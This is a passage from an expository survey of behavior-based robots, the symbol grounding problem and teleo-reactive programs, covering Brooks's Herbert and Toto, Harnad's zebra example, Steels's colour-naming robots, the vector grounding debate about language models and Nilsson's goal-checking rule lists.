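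Even Allen had something like a goal in this layer. In the 1986 paper, Brooks uses the word "goal" for an angle and distance sent to one of the layer's machines. This goal lasts for one trip and specifies a spot relative to the robot, with no name or description. The robot uses odometry to check whether it has reached the spot, so a slipping wheel can make the check wrong.

Such a program can run on very little hardware. Brooks's group controlled each of two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, with a three-layer program on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer steered the car towards moving objects and another stopped it before it hit anything. Together, these two layers made the car follow an object at a short distance, although no part of the program specified this.

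### Herbert and the soda can

Herbert was a much more ambitious project. Jonathan Connell programmed the robot for his doctoral thesis, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989), to collect empty soda cans from offices and bring them back to its home location. The offices were ordinary and had people moving around in them, unlike Shakey's specially prepared rooms. Herbert had more than 40 behaviors, about 15 of which controlled its arm, running on 24 small processors.

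Picking up a can went roughly like this:

1. Herbert wandered around, following walls and using 30 infrared sensors to avoid obstacles.
2. A laser system measured the shapes in front of it. When it picked out something shaped like a can, one behavior drove the robot until its arm was in line with the object, and the wheels stopped.
3. Sensors on the wheels showed that the robot was no longer moving, and this started the arm.
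4. The arm searched the desk with its own sensors and moved the hand until there was a finger on each side of the can.
5. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closed.
6. Once the hand had hold of something, the arm drew back.

Each of these behaviors triggered the next by changing the robot's situation, and none sent messages to any other. The arm started because the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed because something had interrupted the beam. A separate network at the motors settled conflicts when several behaviors issued commands at once.

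This made Herbert good at taking advantage of luck. If a person put a can between its fingers, the hand closed and the arm drew back, just as if Herbert had found the can itself. Herbert had no stored model to update before it could respond this way. PLANEX could also skip steps that had become unnecessary, but only if Shakey's stored model showed that they were.

The same design leads to different errors. Stopped wheels are only indirect evidence of a can, so if Herbert stopped for another reason, its arm might search an empty desk unless another behavior prevented it. A broken beam shows that something is between the fingers, but the object could be a glass. Brooks describes the laser system as recognising "soda-can-like objects".

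He reports that Herbert avoided obstacles, followed walls, recognised cans in real time and found them on a wide variety of cluttered desks. He does not give a count of successes and failures or say how often the robot completed a whole trip, from finding a can to bringing it home. His account is therefore good evidence that the individual skills worked, but weaker evidence that the robot could do the complete task.

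### Where Herbert's goal is

Connell describes collecting and returning cans as Herbert's only goal, but the robot contains no statement of it. The goal is implicit in Connell's choice of behaviors and triggers, and it depends on the offices where the robot works. If cans always stood on the floor, the same program would not collect them. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks accepts Rosenschein and Kaelbling's point that an observer can legitimately talk about a robot's goals even if the robot doesn't manipulate symbols for them.

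Herbert also has no test for the goal as a whole. The beam between its fingers comes closest, but it detects only one moment in the task. By Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition, a broken beam carries the information that Herbert has reached a can only if nothing else ever gets between its fingers. Herbert cannot detect that the offices are free of cans, so it would keep searching after collecting the last one.

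This matters mainly when someone wants to change the robot's job. To make Herbert collect mugs, somebody would have to build a new recogniser and probably change the hand. The program has no place for an instruction to collect cans only from the clock room.

### What Brooks argued

Brooks thought AI researchers had been doing the hardest part of the work themselves. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) gives the example of a hungry person sitting on a chair, with a banana hanging from the ceiling out of reach. A planning program receives a few symbolic facts about the person, the chair and the banana, and searches for a sequence of actions. But anybody looking at the real scene would first have to work out which facts matter. In Brooks's view, this abstraction is the essence of intelligence, and once the researcher has done it, the program has little left to do except search.

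The right abstraction also depends on the task. Brooks points out that a description of boxes, bananas and which objects are above others suits the problem of reaching the bananas, but deciding whether they are rotten might require a quite different description. SRI had likewise chosen the few facts about each box in Shakey's model, so STRIPS could plan as if there were nothing else to know about a box.

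Brooks's alternative was to use the world as its own model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot doesn't need a copy if it senses the world "appropriately and often enough". Such a robot would not rely on an outdated record of where box 2 was after a colleague carried it away overnight. But it could only use the world this way within range of its sensors, so this approach would not have helped Shakey find box 2 from two doorways away.

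Brooks generalized his view as the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. He uses "grounded" in the engineering sense of a working connection through sensors and motors, whereas Harnad, in a paper of the same year, asks what could give symbols meaning for the system itself. A robot built on Brooks's hypothesis must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Brooks adds that typed input and output are no longer of interest because they are not physically grounded, which excludes the order given to Shakey to block a door.

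Brooks supports this with the history of evolution. He dates single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, insects to about 450 million years ago, and the invention of writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He infers that moving and sensing in a changing world are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can do those things.

Brooks argues that robots based on symbols have performed worse than physically grounded ones, in reply to the view that symbols were the key invention and made progress fast. His comparison isn't very strong, because the robots were doing different things. Allen and Herbert coped with moving people, which Shakey could not do, but Shakey could take an order about a particular door and box. Brooks admits that the successes of the two approaches are sometimes hard to compare, because they have tackled abilities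 in such different orders.

Herbert would refute Newell and Simon's hypothesis only if the robot had general intelligence, and nobody claimed that it did. Brooks accepts that their hypothesis and his own are both empirical, and that both sides rely on hope. Classical AI had shown sophisticated reasoning in very simple domains, and its supporters hoped to make it robust. Brooks's group hoped to develop more sophisticated behavior from the simple behavior it had already shown in complicated surroundings.

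In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks rejected AI's traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but he allowed partial models of the world, in which a layer extracts only the aspects it needs. For example, Allen's repulsive forces represent where the obstacles are for a fraction of a second and for one purpose, and no other program has to use the same definition of an obstacle. Brooks was correcting the many readers who had concluded from the title *Intelligence Without Representation* that he rejected every kind of internal representation.

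### Tasks that need concepts

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, accepts that a robot can do a surprising amount without reasoning. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, may be able to place each piece by looking closely at the shapes and gaps, without thinking ahead. But Kirsh takes Brooks to believe that nearly all human activity can be done this way, and he doubts that.

He frames the dispute in terms of concepts because the word "representation" is too loose to settle it. The wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that vary with things in the world, such as the edge of an object. If that is enough for representation, the robots contain many representations. Having a concept requires more. An agent with the concept "red" can recognise what red things have in common and consider that some other object might also be red. Concepts also let an agent judge that an object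 it sees now is the same one it saw before.

Kirsh gives several kinds of activity that seem to need this:

- predicting what other agents will do
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, as when someone takes precautions against a future danger
- following a new recipe or taking advice
- solving a practical problem, such as how much paper it takes to wrap a parcel
- creative activities, including much of our use of language

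He argues that these are a normal part of life and that using concepts need not be slow. A person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second.

The order to block a door with box 2 requires at least three of these abilities. The robot has to take an instruction, act on a box it can't see, and recognise that box when it gets there. Another program from Brooks's group enabled a robot to follow objects without the last ability. It combined two unreliable visual routines, one that tracked a patch in the image and one that detected motion, and switched to the other when one failed. The robot followed a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a drinking mug. But the program didn't represent objects as identifiable things, so if box 1 started moving just as box 2 stopped, nothing in the program would keep the robot following box 2.

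Brooks had often heard that his robots couldn't do one thing or another. He replied that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb a mountain, and that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. He admitted that he hoped to explain all of intelligence eventually, but asked for the same freedom to proceed step by step that classical AI had enjoyed. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but it doesn't answer Kirsh's question of whether the same approach would work for the later steps.

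### Intelligence without robots

In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but he objected to the emphasis on physical machines and argued that the environments could be operating systems or databases. His group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", a software robot that worked in UNIX. It could sense by listing the files in a directory and act by moving or deleting them. Other people used the same computers and changed things without telling it, so its information was incomplete and could become outdated.

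Etzioni argues that such agents are cheaper to build and experiment with. They also let researchers study planning and reasoning without first solving vision and movement, problems he thought were pushing aside the central questions of AI.

Brooks could reply with his argument about abstraction. A file has an exact name, and the operating system ensures that the name leads to the file. Shakey's programmers had to create that connection between the name BOX2 and a physical box, and it often broke. A softbot therefore starts with the hard part already done. Etzioni could answer that engineers designed UNIX for people to use, not to make an AI program look clever, so using it is different from choosing convenient facts about bananas. Both points seem right. Softbots are a fair test of planning in a world that changes, but they reveal little about how a robot with a camera can tell whether a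 door is blocked.

### Layers that interfere

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone (1991) raise a more practical objection in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture*, arguing that the design isn't modular enough. Because higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, engineers can't design the layers independently, and the system becomes harder to change as it grows.

In Allen, for example, the wander layer adds its random direction to the force that the avoid layer computes from the sonar. An engineer might replace the avoid layer with a better one that outputs "turn left" or "turn right" instead of a force. The new layer would work well alone, but the wander layer would have nothing to add its direction to. The explore layer uses the same sum, so it would fail too.

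Brooks could cite Genghis, a six-legged walking robot, as counterevidence. His group added its abilities one at a time. They first got it to stand, then to walk without sensing, and later to adjust to rough ground, lift its feet over obstacles and follow people. Brooks reports that they added each ability without altering the network that already worked. A newer programming language from his group also grouped the machines into behaviors and prevented one behavior from accessing the inside of another.

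These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Behaviors in the new language can still suppress and inhibit each other's messages, so a designer who adds a behavior must know what those messages do. Lower layers are also easier to leave alone when the robot's body stays the same and the new skills build on walking. In 1990, Brooks himself described getting many behaviors to work together, "more than a dozen" for example, as an unsolved problem.

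### Toto: a map made of behaviors

Experiments could partly test Kirsh's point about things beyond the reach of the senses. Maja Matarić, a student in Brooks's group, built a robot that could go to places it couldn't see. The title of her 1992 paper on it, *Integration of Representation into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, mentions both representation and goals, which people thought such robots couldn't have.

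Her robot, Toto, had twelve sonar sensors and a compass. Its lower behaviors let it wander safely and follow walls and corridors, and others recognised a few types of landmark, such as a wall, a corridor or an area of clutter. Toto also had a supply of identical behaviors that were initially unused. It made and used its map like this:

1. When Toto recognised a new landmark, one of the unused behaviors became the record of that place.
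2. If two landmarks were next to each other, a link formed between their behaviors.
3. When Toto came back to a landmark, its behavior became more active, which marked the robot's position on the map.
4. A person chose a destination by pressing buttons on the robot.
5. A signal spread from the behavior for that destination along the links. When it reached the behavior for the robot's present position, Toto could use it to head for the next landmark on the way.

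The signal kept spreading throughout the trip, so Toto never needed a complete route. If Toto took a wrong turn but recognised where it was, the signal would reach it through a different link and direct it from there. Shakey, by contrast, needed PLANEX to find a point in the old plan that fitted the new situation, or STRIPS to make another plan.

Many corridors produce similar sonar readings, so Toto could mistake one place for another. Whitehead and Ballard's learning agents had the same problem, which is called perceptual aliasing. Matarić first added expectations based on where the robot had just been, which helped it recover when it got lost. She then added a rough estimate of position based on its compass headings. Brooks reports that she made both additions by adding new behaviors to the network, and that each improved the robot's performance.

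Toto therefore has a goal that a person can change while the robot is running. The goal is one behavior in the map, which the person selects with buttons. Toto continually updates an estimate of its position, and the goal test checks whether that estimate has reached the selected behavior. The test gives the wrong result if Toto mistakes one corridor for another, or if somebody moves furniture that it used as a landmark.

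Brooks presents Toto as a success for his approach because the map has no central data structure for other programs to read. This differs from Shakey, but the map is still a stored model. It records facts about places the robot can't currently sense, and those facts can become outdated. It works well mainly because walls and corridors rarely move. If Toto recorded the locations of soda cans this way, the cans would often be gone when it arrived.

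Toto answers only part of Kirsh's objection. It shows that a behavior-based robot can act on something out of sight and accept a simple instruction, but the only instructions it can accept are destinations already in its map. Toto can't combine a place with a property, as in "the corridor with the blocked door", or consider what would happen if a corridor were closed. It also only has to recognise particular places, not particular movable objects, so it would not solve the problem of telling box 2 from box 1.

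Toto is also some evidence against Hartley and Pipitone, since Matarić could add mapping on top of wandering and then improve it without starting again. But Toto is one robot with one main task, and its layers mostly needed the same information about landmarks. Etzioni's argument is about where to do AI research, so a better robot doesn't affect it.

### Maes on giving such agents goals

Pattie Maes argued against wiring goals into agents in *Situated Agents Can Have Goals* (1990), published in the same collection as *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. A designer who wires in a goal has to decide in advance what the agent should do in every situation, and the agent can't easily take on a different goal later. Maes wanted to keep the fast response of Brooks's robots but give the agent explicit goals that could change while it was running.

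Her agents consist of modules with conditions, an add list and a delete list, much like STRIPS operators, but there is no planner to arrange them into a sequence. Each module has a number called its activation level, which rises and falls as follows:

- A module gains activation if some of its conditions are true now.
- It gains activation if it would achieve one of the agent's goals.
- It loses activation if it would undo a goal that the agent has already achieved.
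- A module whose conditions aren't all true passes activation back to modules that could make the missing ones true.
- A module that is ready to run passes activation forward to modules that could run after it.
- Modules reduce the activation of others that would undo their conditions.

The agent runs the module with the highest activation if all its conditions are true and its level is above a threshold. If no module qualifies, the threshold drops and the process repeats.

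Suppose a robot has one module for going to a box and another for pushing the box to a door, and its goal is for the box to be at the door. The goal activates the pushing module, but the robot isn't next to the box yet, so the pushing module passes activation to the module for going to the box. The robot can already see the box, which activates that module further, so it runs. When the robot reaches the box, the pushing module is ready and takes over. If someone drags the box away, the condition for pushing becomes false and the robot goes after the box again. If someone removes the goal, the pushing module no longer receives activation from it.

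This is close to the backward search that STRIPS used, but it happens a little at a time while the robot acts. Maes's method responds more quickly to changes, and it has no finished plan to go out of date. But unlike STRIPS, it doesn't prove that the actions will lead to the goal. The agent's choices depend on numerical settings, such as how strongly goals count compared with the current situation. The agent may follow opportunities that don't help if the current situation counts for too much, or ignore useful ones if the goals do.

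Maes's modules also have no variables. Like Agre and Chapman, she referred to objects by their role in the activity, so the pushing module would apply to "the box I am pushing". The network could have the goal of getting that box to the door, but some other part of the robot would have to make sure it was box 2.

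## Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In every agent described so far, a programmer decided what "box" or "bee" stood for and connected the symbol to the thing. Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, asked how a machine's symbols could mean something to the machine itself, which is grounding in the philosophical sense. His 1990 paper is about explaining the human mind, but the solution he proposed relies on learned detectors for things like horses and stripes, and a robot could use similar detectors to test whether its goals have been met.

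### Symbols that lead only to symbols

Harnad was arguing against the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, a theory close to Newell and Simon's hypothesis. He defines a symbol system strictly. It contains physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, and explicit rules for combining and changing them. The rules also consist of tokens and depend only on the tokens' shapes, but people can consistently interpret the whole system as being about objects and situations.

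A thermostat isn't a symbol system under Harnad's definition. It turns the furnace on below 70 degrees, but it doesn't contain that rule in a written form whose parts it could recombine into other rules. STRIPS, Shakey's planner, fits the definition well. The English names in Shakey's software were there to help the programmers. If someone replaced BLOCKED with Q7 and BOX2 with Q8 throughout, STRIPS would find the same plan, because it only checks whether strings match.

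Harnad gives two examples of the problem. One is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. Suppose a computer could answer written questions in Chinese so well that nobody could tell its answers from those of a Chinese speaker. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines carrying out the program himself. He receives Chinese characters, follows rules for handling them by shape, and passes other characters back. He does everything the computer does without understanding any of the Chinese. Harnad concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either, and that its symbols, like the words in a book, would have meaning only because people can read them.

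Müller points out a gap in this argument. The whole system of man, rules, inputs and outputs might understand Chinese even if the man in the room doesn't. He thinks Searle really set the task of explaining how a system can understand something when the part that handles the symbols does not.

Harnad illustrates the problem with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone trying to learn Chinese from it can look up a character but will find only more characters, whose entries lead to still others. An adult might just manage this, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by relying on a language they already know and on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and a machine that has only symbols is in the same position.

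The usual answer was that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way, for example through a camera. Harnad replied that this treats the hardest part as a detail, because picking out the objects that the symbols refer to may be nearly as difficult as explaining thought. Experience with Shakey supports him to some extent, since giving its planner a name like BOX2 was easy compared with keeping that name matched to an actual box.

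Harnad also blames ungrounded symbols for the frame problem. A program may answer questions about a scene sensibly but then fail to infer that a phone still exists after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. He thinks adding more symbolic rules will never cover all such cases. His diagnosis seems only partly right. A robot that can recognise phones could go back and look, but a planner has to predict what will be true after actions it hasn't taken yet, which no detector can observe.

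### How "zebra" gets its meaning

Harnad's solution starts with two abilities. Discrimination is judging whether two things look the same and, if not, how different they are. Identification is giving something a name, such as "horse", that also applies to other things of its kind.

Harnad proposes iconic representations for discrimination, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. A system could superimpose two of these copies to measure how much they differ. Copies aren't enough to identify a horse, because horses look different from every angle and their copies shade gradually into those of mules and donkeys. Identification therefore also requires categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from things the system might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn most of these features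 from examples.

A system could then learn about zebras like this:

1. It sees many animals and forms an iconic representation of each view.
2. It guesses which ones are horses and receives feedback on the names. A neural network adjusts the weight of each feature until the guesses are right.
3. It learns to recognise stripes in the same way.
4. Somebody tells it that `zebra = horse & stripes`.
5. When it sees a zebra for the first time, both detectors respond, and it can name the animal.

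Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in direct experience, a system can learn "zebra" from a description that combines them, so it needs direct experience for only a basic set of words. Harnad counts a label such as "horse" as a symbol only if the system can combine it with other names into statements, not merely produce it on seeing a horse. He thinks a system needs both networks, which connect its names to the senses, and symbols, which it can combine.

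### The same detector for opposite goals

To apply this to the door-blocking order, a robot would have to learn detectors for boxes, doorways and the relation between them. The zebra example needs no such relation because both properties belong to one animal. If a robot only combined "box" and "doorway", the result would be true whenever both were in view, even if the box was at the far end of the room. The detectors would also recognise kinds of object, not individual objects, so "box" would fit box 1 as well as box 2.

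With suitable detectors, the robot could check its goal against the current camera image instead of relying on a formula that an action routine had written into a model. Its errors would come from its training examples. Harnad calls learned features provisional because they distinguish a category only from the alternatives the system has encountered so far. A zebra detector built as he describes would also classify a horse in a striped blanket as a zebra. A robot that had learned to tell boxes from people might classify a large suitcase as a box.

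Harnad explains how a word connects to what a system senses, but he leaves open why the system should try to make a statement containing that word true. A robot meant to block doorways and a robot meant to keep them clear would need the same detector for blocked doorways, so even a perfect detector gives a robot no reason to block a doorway. Harnad also sets motor skills aside in a note, assuming that his account will extend to them.

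This fits his purpose, because the human abilities he wants to explain are mainly recognising and describing things. He proposes testing whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He accepts that a system could pass this test without experiencing any meaning. He also says that grounding is strictly a problem only for models of the mind, although he expects that it could improve performance in robotics and machine vision.

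### Whether the meaning can come from outside

In Harnad's scheme, somebody has to tell the network which animals are horses. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, object that this assumes what he wanted to explain. They propose a test called the zero semantical commitment condition, which has three parts:

- The agent may not start with any built-in meanings.
- It may not receive meanings from anybody who already has them.
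- It may have abilities of its own, such as perception and computation, as long as these don't already involve meaning.

Taddeo and Floridi review eight proposals and conclude that all of them fail. Harnad's fails because a person who already knows what horses are has to choose the training examples and correct the answers. Some networks look for patterns without being given names, but Taddeo and Floridi argue that these need built-in biases, and that a person must still check whether the patterns make sense.

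Ron Sun's proposal brings in goals. His program CLARION learns by trial and error which actions are useful, and its concepts are supposed to get their meaning from that use. Taddeo and Floridi reply that the programmer decided what the task was, what counted as success and when to give a reward. They think letting programs evolve doesn't help, because the programmer chooses the formula that determines which ones survive. They also think that building robots without symbols, as Brooks did, only postpones the problem until somebody wants the robots to use language.

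It is hard to see what could satisfy such a strict condition. Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen proposed an agent that records its distance from an object at regular intervals. If the distance is 2,000 millimetres and then 2,015, the agent is moving away. In a simulation of 100 encounters between agents, similar records formed groups that corresponded to events such as chasing, making contact and escaping, without anyone labelling them. Taddeo and Floridi reject this too, because the programmer supplied the coordinates for plotting distance against time. But they allow an agent to have perceptual and computational abilities, and plotting a distance seems to be one of these. They don't give a clear way to tell a permitted ability from a meaning supplied by the programmer.

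Müller argues that nothing can meet the condition. He holds that meaning requires goals, which an agent must either be born with or get from outside, and the condition seems to forbid both. It would apparently also rule out the way meaning developed in animals, which inherit many of their goals.

Müller applies this to the solution that Taddeo and Floridi (2007) offered in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*. They argue that a symbol gets its first meaning from an internal state of the agent that goes with one of its actions, such as following a wall, and they insist that the action's purpose plays no part in this. Müller replies that an agent without a purpose is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, and nothing it does could count as using a symbol correctly. If the agent does have a purpose, it breaks their condition. His strong reply suggests that the condition shows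 more about how Taddeo and Floridi define the problem than about what robots can do.

They are right that when a person chooses the categories, labels the examples and sets the goal, a robot's success is weak evidence that it could have formed its own concepts. They don't deny that such robots may work. An engineer who wants a robot to block a door can let people supply the categories and labels, and will usually insist on choosing the goal.

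### Robots that invent words for colours

The roboticist Luc Steels agreed that people should not provide the help, but thought that robots could ground their symbols without it. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), he accepts that Shakey's symbols had a working connection to the world, but doesn't count this as a solution because its programmers supplied the meanings. He also excludes robots that learn from labelled examples, because people select the examples and supply words from an existing language.

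His group's robots therefore had to invent their own words. In one experiment, they were humanoids called QRIO, about two feet tall, with cameras, microphones and hands that could point. The robots started with no colour categories and no words, and they played a guessing game at a table with colour samples on it:

1. One robot becomes the speaker, at random, and chooses a sample.
2. It looks for a category that fits this sample and none of the others. A category is a region of similar colours around a typical one. If no category works, the robot creates a new one.
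3. It says its word for that category. If it has no word yet, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
4. The other robot, the hearer, finds the category that it connects with this word and points to the sample that fits. If the word is new, it has to guess the meaning from the feedback after the game.
5. If the hearer has pointed to the right sample, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category, and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the link they used.

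Suppose the samples are red, green and blue, and the speaker chooses the red one. A category that covers both red and orange is enough to identify it, because green and blue fall outside. If the experimenters add an orange sample, that category covers two of the samples, so the robot needs a narrower one. When all the samples were shades of blue, the robots came to make very fine distinctions among them.

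The group ran this with a population of 20 agents, and could load different agents into the same robot bodies. The agents used successful words more often, which made those words more successful, and the population settled on a shared vocabulary. By the end, the agents succeeded almost every time, whereas agents without coordinated words and categories would have succeeded only by chance. Agents that practised telling colours apart without naming them also learned to do it, but their categories differed much more from one agent to another. Talking to each other had therefore led the agents to divide up the colours in similar ways.

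This is an advance on labelled examples because no person told the robots where red ends and orange begins, or which word to use. Taddeo and Floridi discuss a related game by Paul Vogt and compare it to several people trying to learn Chinese from the same dictionary. That comparison doesn't fit Steels's robots well, since they can see the samples and point to them, and a robot that guesses wrong can be seen pointing at the wrong sample.

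The claim to have solved the whole problem is harder to accept. The robots invented words and categories, but the experimenters decided that the game would be about colour and supplied its rules, a common aim and a scoring method. Müller's complaint that the programmers defined success applies here, and Steels's own account of meaning makes it more serious. Steels says that a feature is meaningful to someone if it matters for something, such as survival or navigation. A mushroom's colour matters to a person because it may show that the mushroom is poisonous, whereas a sample's colour matters to the robot only because the program changes some scores after each round.

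Steels could answer that people didn't choose to need food either. If evolution can set people's standard of success and their meanings are still their own, perhaps the same is true of a robot whose standard is set by a programmer. The disagreement is then about whether the origin of a standard matters, which more experiments with colours won't settle.

The limits are more practical for a robot with a job to do. After enough games, a robot could understand "bolima" well enough to point to the right sample. But to make it push the bolima box in front of a door, somebody would have to give it that goal, the skills and the test for success. The robot would also have to learn what "in front of" means. Steels's group ran other experiments on spatial words, in which robots had to allow for another robot's left being their right.

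### Language models and the octopus

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. They appear to have learned from the dictionary alone and still use words sensibly. They turn words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, whereas STRIPS stored symbols with rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how these numbers could be about anything, and call this the vector grounding problem.

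A story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrates the problem. Two people on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It may send a sensible reply about coconuts without ever having come across one, so the reply may seem to mean something only to the person who reads it.

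To show why adding cameras and other sensors would not be enough, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network that learns to predict these recordings would connect words with sights and movements, much as Harnad wanted. But like a language model, it would have learned only from records of people's contact with the world.

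In their view, two conditions must hold. The model's internal states must be causally connected to things in the world so that they carry information about them, and the model must use that information. The model must also have a history that gives those states a function, because otherwise there would be no difference between representing something correctly and misrepresenting it.

They get the causal connection from the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, but they can still think about it. A language model could be connected to uranium through other people in the same way.

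The history is more difficult, because predicting the next word correctly only requires matching other text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true. A second program learns to predict these rankings, and the model learns to produce answers that this program scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements about the world, so a false answer is a failure and not just an unlikely string of words. They don't claim that the model understands its answers.

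This last step is open to doubt. The people who rank answers reward those they believe are true, so the model may have acquired only the function of producing answers they approve of. If they all wrongly think that a certain door is blocked, they reward the model for saying so. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that having a function doesn't require performing it well, and that truth is still a large part of why people prefer some answers. Whether that is enough depends on whether the rewards are explained by the truth of the answers or only by people's approval, and for many questions both explanations fit.

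Harnad doesn't accept their argument. He distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from one's own experience, from indirect grounding, which comes from other people's descriptions. Descriptions work only for someone who has already grounded enough words directly. A person can learn "uranium" from a book because they have handled metal and felt heavy things. A model that has only had text has no directly grounded words to build on, such as "horse" and "stripes" in the zebra example. This is probably the best reason to think that text alone is not enough.

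The symbol grounding problem has less force against newer systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since the first version of their paper in 2023, language models increasingly work with images, other kinds of data and external tools. A model that has learned from captioned pictures of horses has something close to Harnad's categorical representation of a horse, though people took the pictures and wrote the captions.

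In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a connection to things in the world is what matters, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives more importance to the relations among words. When people use words to refer to things, they leave traces in how those words occur together, and training may turn these traces into stable relations among numbers. Some evidence for such relations comes from the language model GPT-3, which could give roughly the right computer codes for colour names after seeing a few examples of other names paired with their codes. But Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a matching structure is not enough, because it is easy to find some way of mapping one set of things onto another. Something else has to make the numbers be about colours, and human use of the words is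 the obvious candidate.

Others think that language models avoid the problem instead of solving it. They might argue that text already has meaning because its writers interacted with the world, so a model that learns from it receives meaning from outside, which Taddeo and Floridi's condition forbids. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that this confuses where a meaning comes from with whether the model has it. Children also learn most of their words from people who already know them.

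One could also argue that these models never faced the problem. By Harnad's 1990 definition, neural networks aren't symbol systems, and he listed their freedom from the symbol grounding problem as one of their strengths. He also limited the problem to models of the mind, and many people want a language model only to be useful. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether such models could be just as successful without any connection between their words and the world. If they could, their success would not be evidence of such a connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to the point about symbols that relating numbers only to other numbers is no better than relating words only to other words.

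Even if a language model's word "blocked" does refer to blocked doorways, a robot can't tell from that whether the door in front of it is blocked now. An engineer who uses such a model to control a robot still has to connect the model to current sensor data and give it a goal.

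## Teleo-reactive programs: goals as conditions checked all the time

In the early 1990s, Nilsson returned to a problem left over from Shakey, whose plan executor could not react while an action routine was running. Similarly, an ordinary program that calls another waits for it to return. Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994) proposes a kind of program in which the robot continuously checks its goal, an idea he took from continuous feedback in control theory. "Teleo" means that the program heads for a goal, and "reactive" means that it responds to changes on the way.

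### A list with the goal at the top

A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition *K* and an action *a*:

```
K1 → a1
K2 → a2
 ...
Km → am
```

K1 is the goal, and a1 is to do nothing. The robot always performs the action paired with the first true condition on the list. Most actions, such as "move", continue until a different condition becomes the first true one, whereas "move forward one meter" finishes by itself. Shakey's action routines also tested their rows in order, but only between actions.

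The door-blocking order could become this program:

| Rule | Condition | Action | Should achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Box 2 is in front of the door | None | |
| 2 | Box 2 is between the robot and the door, and the robot is facing it | Move forward | Condition 1 |
| 3 | Box 2 is between the robot and the door | Rotate | Condition 2 |
| 4 | The robot is in the same room as box 2 | Drive towards the far side of box 2 | Condition 3 |
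| 5 | Always true | Drive towards the room with box 2 | Condition 4 |

Shakey starts two doorways away, so only condition 5 is true and it drives to the clock room. Once inside, it follows rule 4 and drives to the far side of the box. It then rotates to face the box and moves forward, pushing the box until condition 1 becomes true, and then stops.

If a colleague drags the box aside during the push, conditions 2 and 3 become false, so the robot stops pushing immediately and drives round the box again under rule 4. It doesn't need a separate program to detect the error or a new plan to recover from it.

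The colleague might instead help by pushing box 2 into place while Shakey is still in the mystery room. If a sensor such as a camera above the door detects this, the robot stops where it is. Without such a sensor, it drives on to the clock room and stops when it sees the box. The program keeps running after the robot succeeds, so if someone moves the box an hour later, the robot goes back to work.

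The door and the box can be variables that get their values when the program starts. Nilsson thinks of a running program as a circuit, like the ones Gapps produces, but the robot builds it at run time and only for the values it needs. A person could therefore order Shakey to use a different box without recompiling anything. The values can also change during a run, for example when the robot has to drive to a moving target.

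### Why the robot should reach its goal

Nilsson defines two properties that a good program should have. One is the regression property, which holds if each condition below the goal is the weakest one under which continuing its rule's action will eventually make some higher condition true. "Weakest" means that the condition includes no unnecessary requirements. For example, if rule 2 also required the box to be at least a foot away, moving forward would make the condition false before the push began.

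A program is complete if at least one of its conditions is true in every possible situation:

`K1 ∨ K2 ∨ ... ∨ Km is always true`

The door program is complete because of its last rule. A program that is complete and has the regression property is universal, and Nilsson points out that a universal program always achieves its goal if there are no errors in sensing or action. The robot always has something to do because the program is complete, and the regression property ensures that whatever it does eventually makes a higher condition true. The first true condition therefore keeps moving up the list. The door program has five rules, so this can happen at most four times before the robot reaches the goal.

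Real actions do fail. Scott Benson, one of Nilsson's doctoral students, worked out what would still guarantee success. Benson (1996), in *Learning Action Models for Reactive Autonomous Agents*, shows that the robot will still reach its goal with probability 1 under three assumptions:

- Each attempt at an action has some chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts.
- An action that fails eventually makes its own condition false, instead of continuing without any effect.
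- After a failure, at least one condition in the program is still true.

Starting from any rule, the robot then has some chance of reaching the goal without another failure. If *p* is the smallest of these chances, the probability that the robot has not succeeded after *n* attempts is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3, this is less than 3 per cent after ten attempts.

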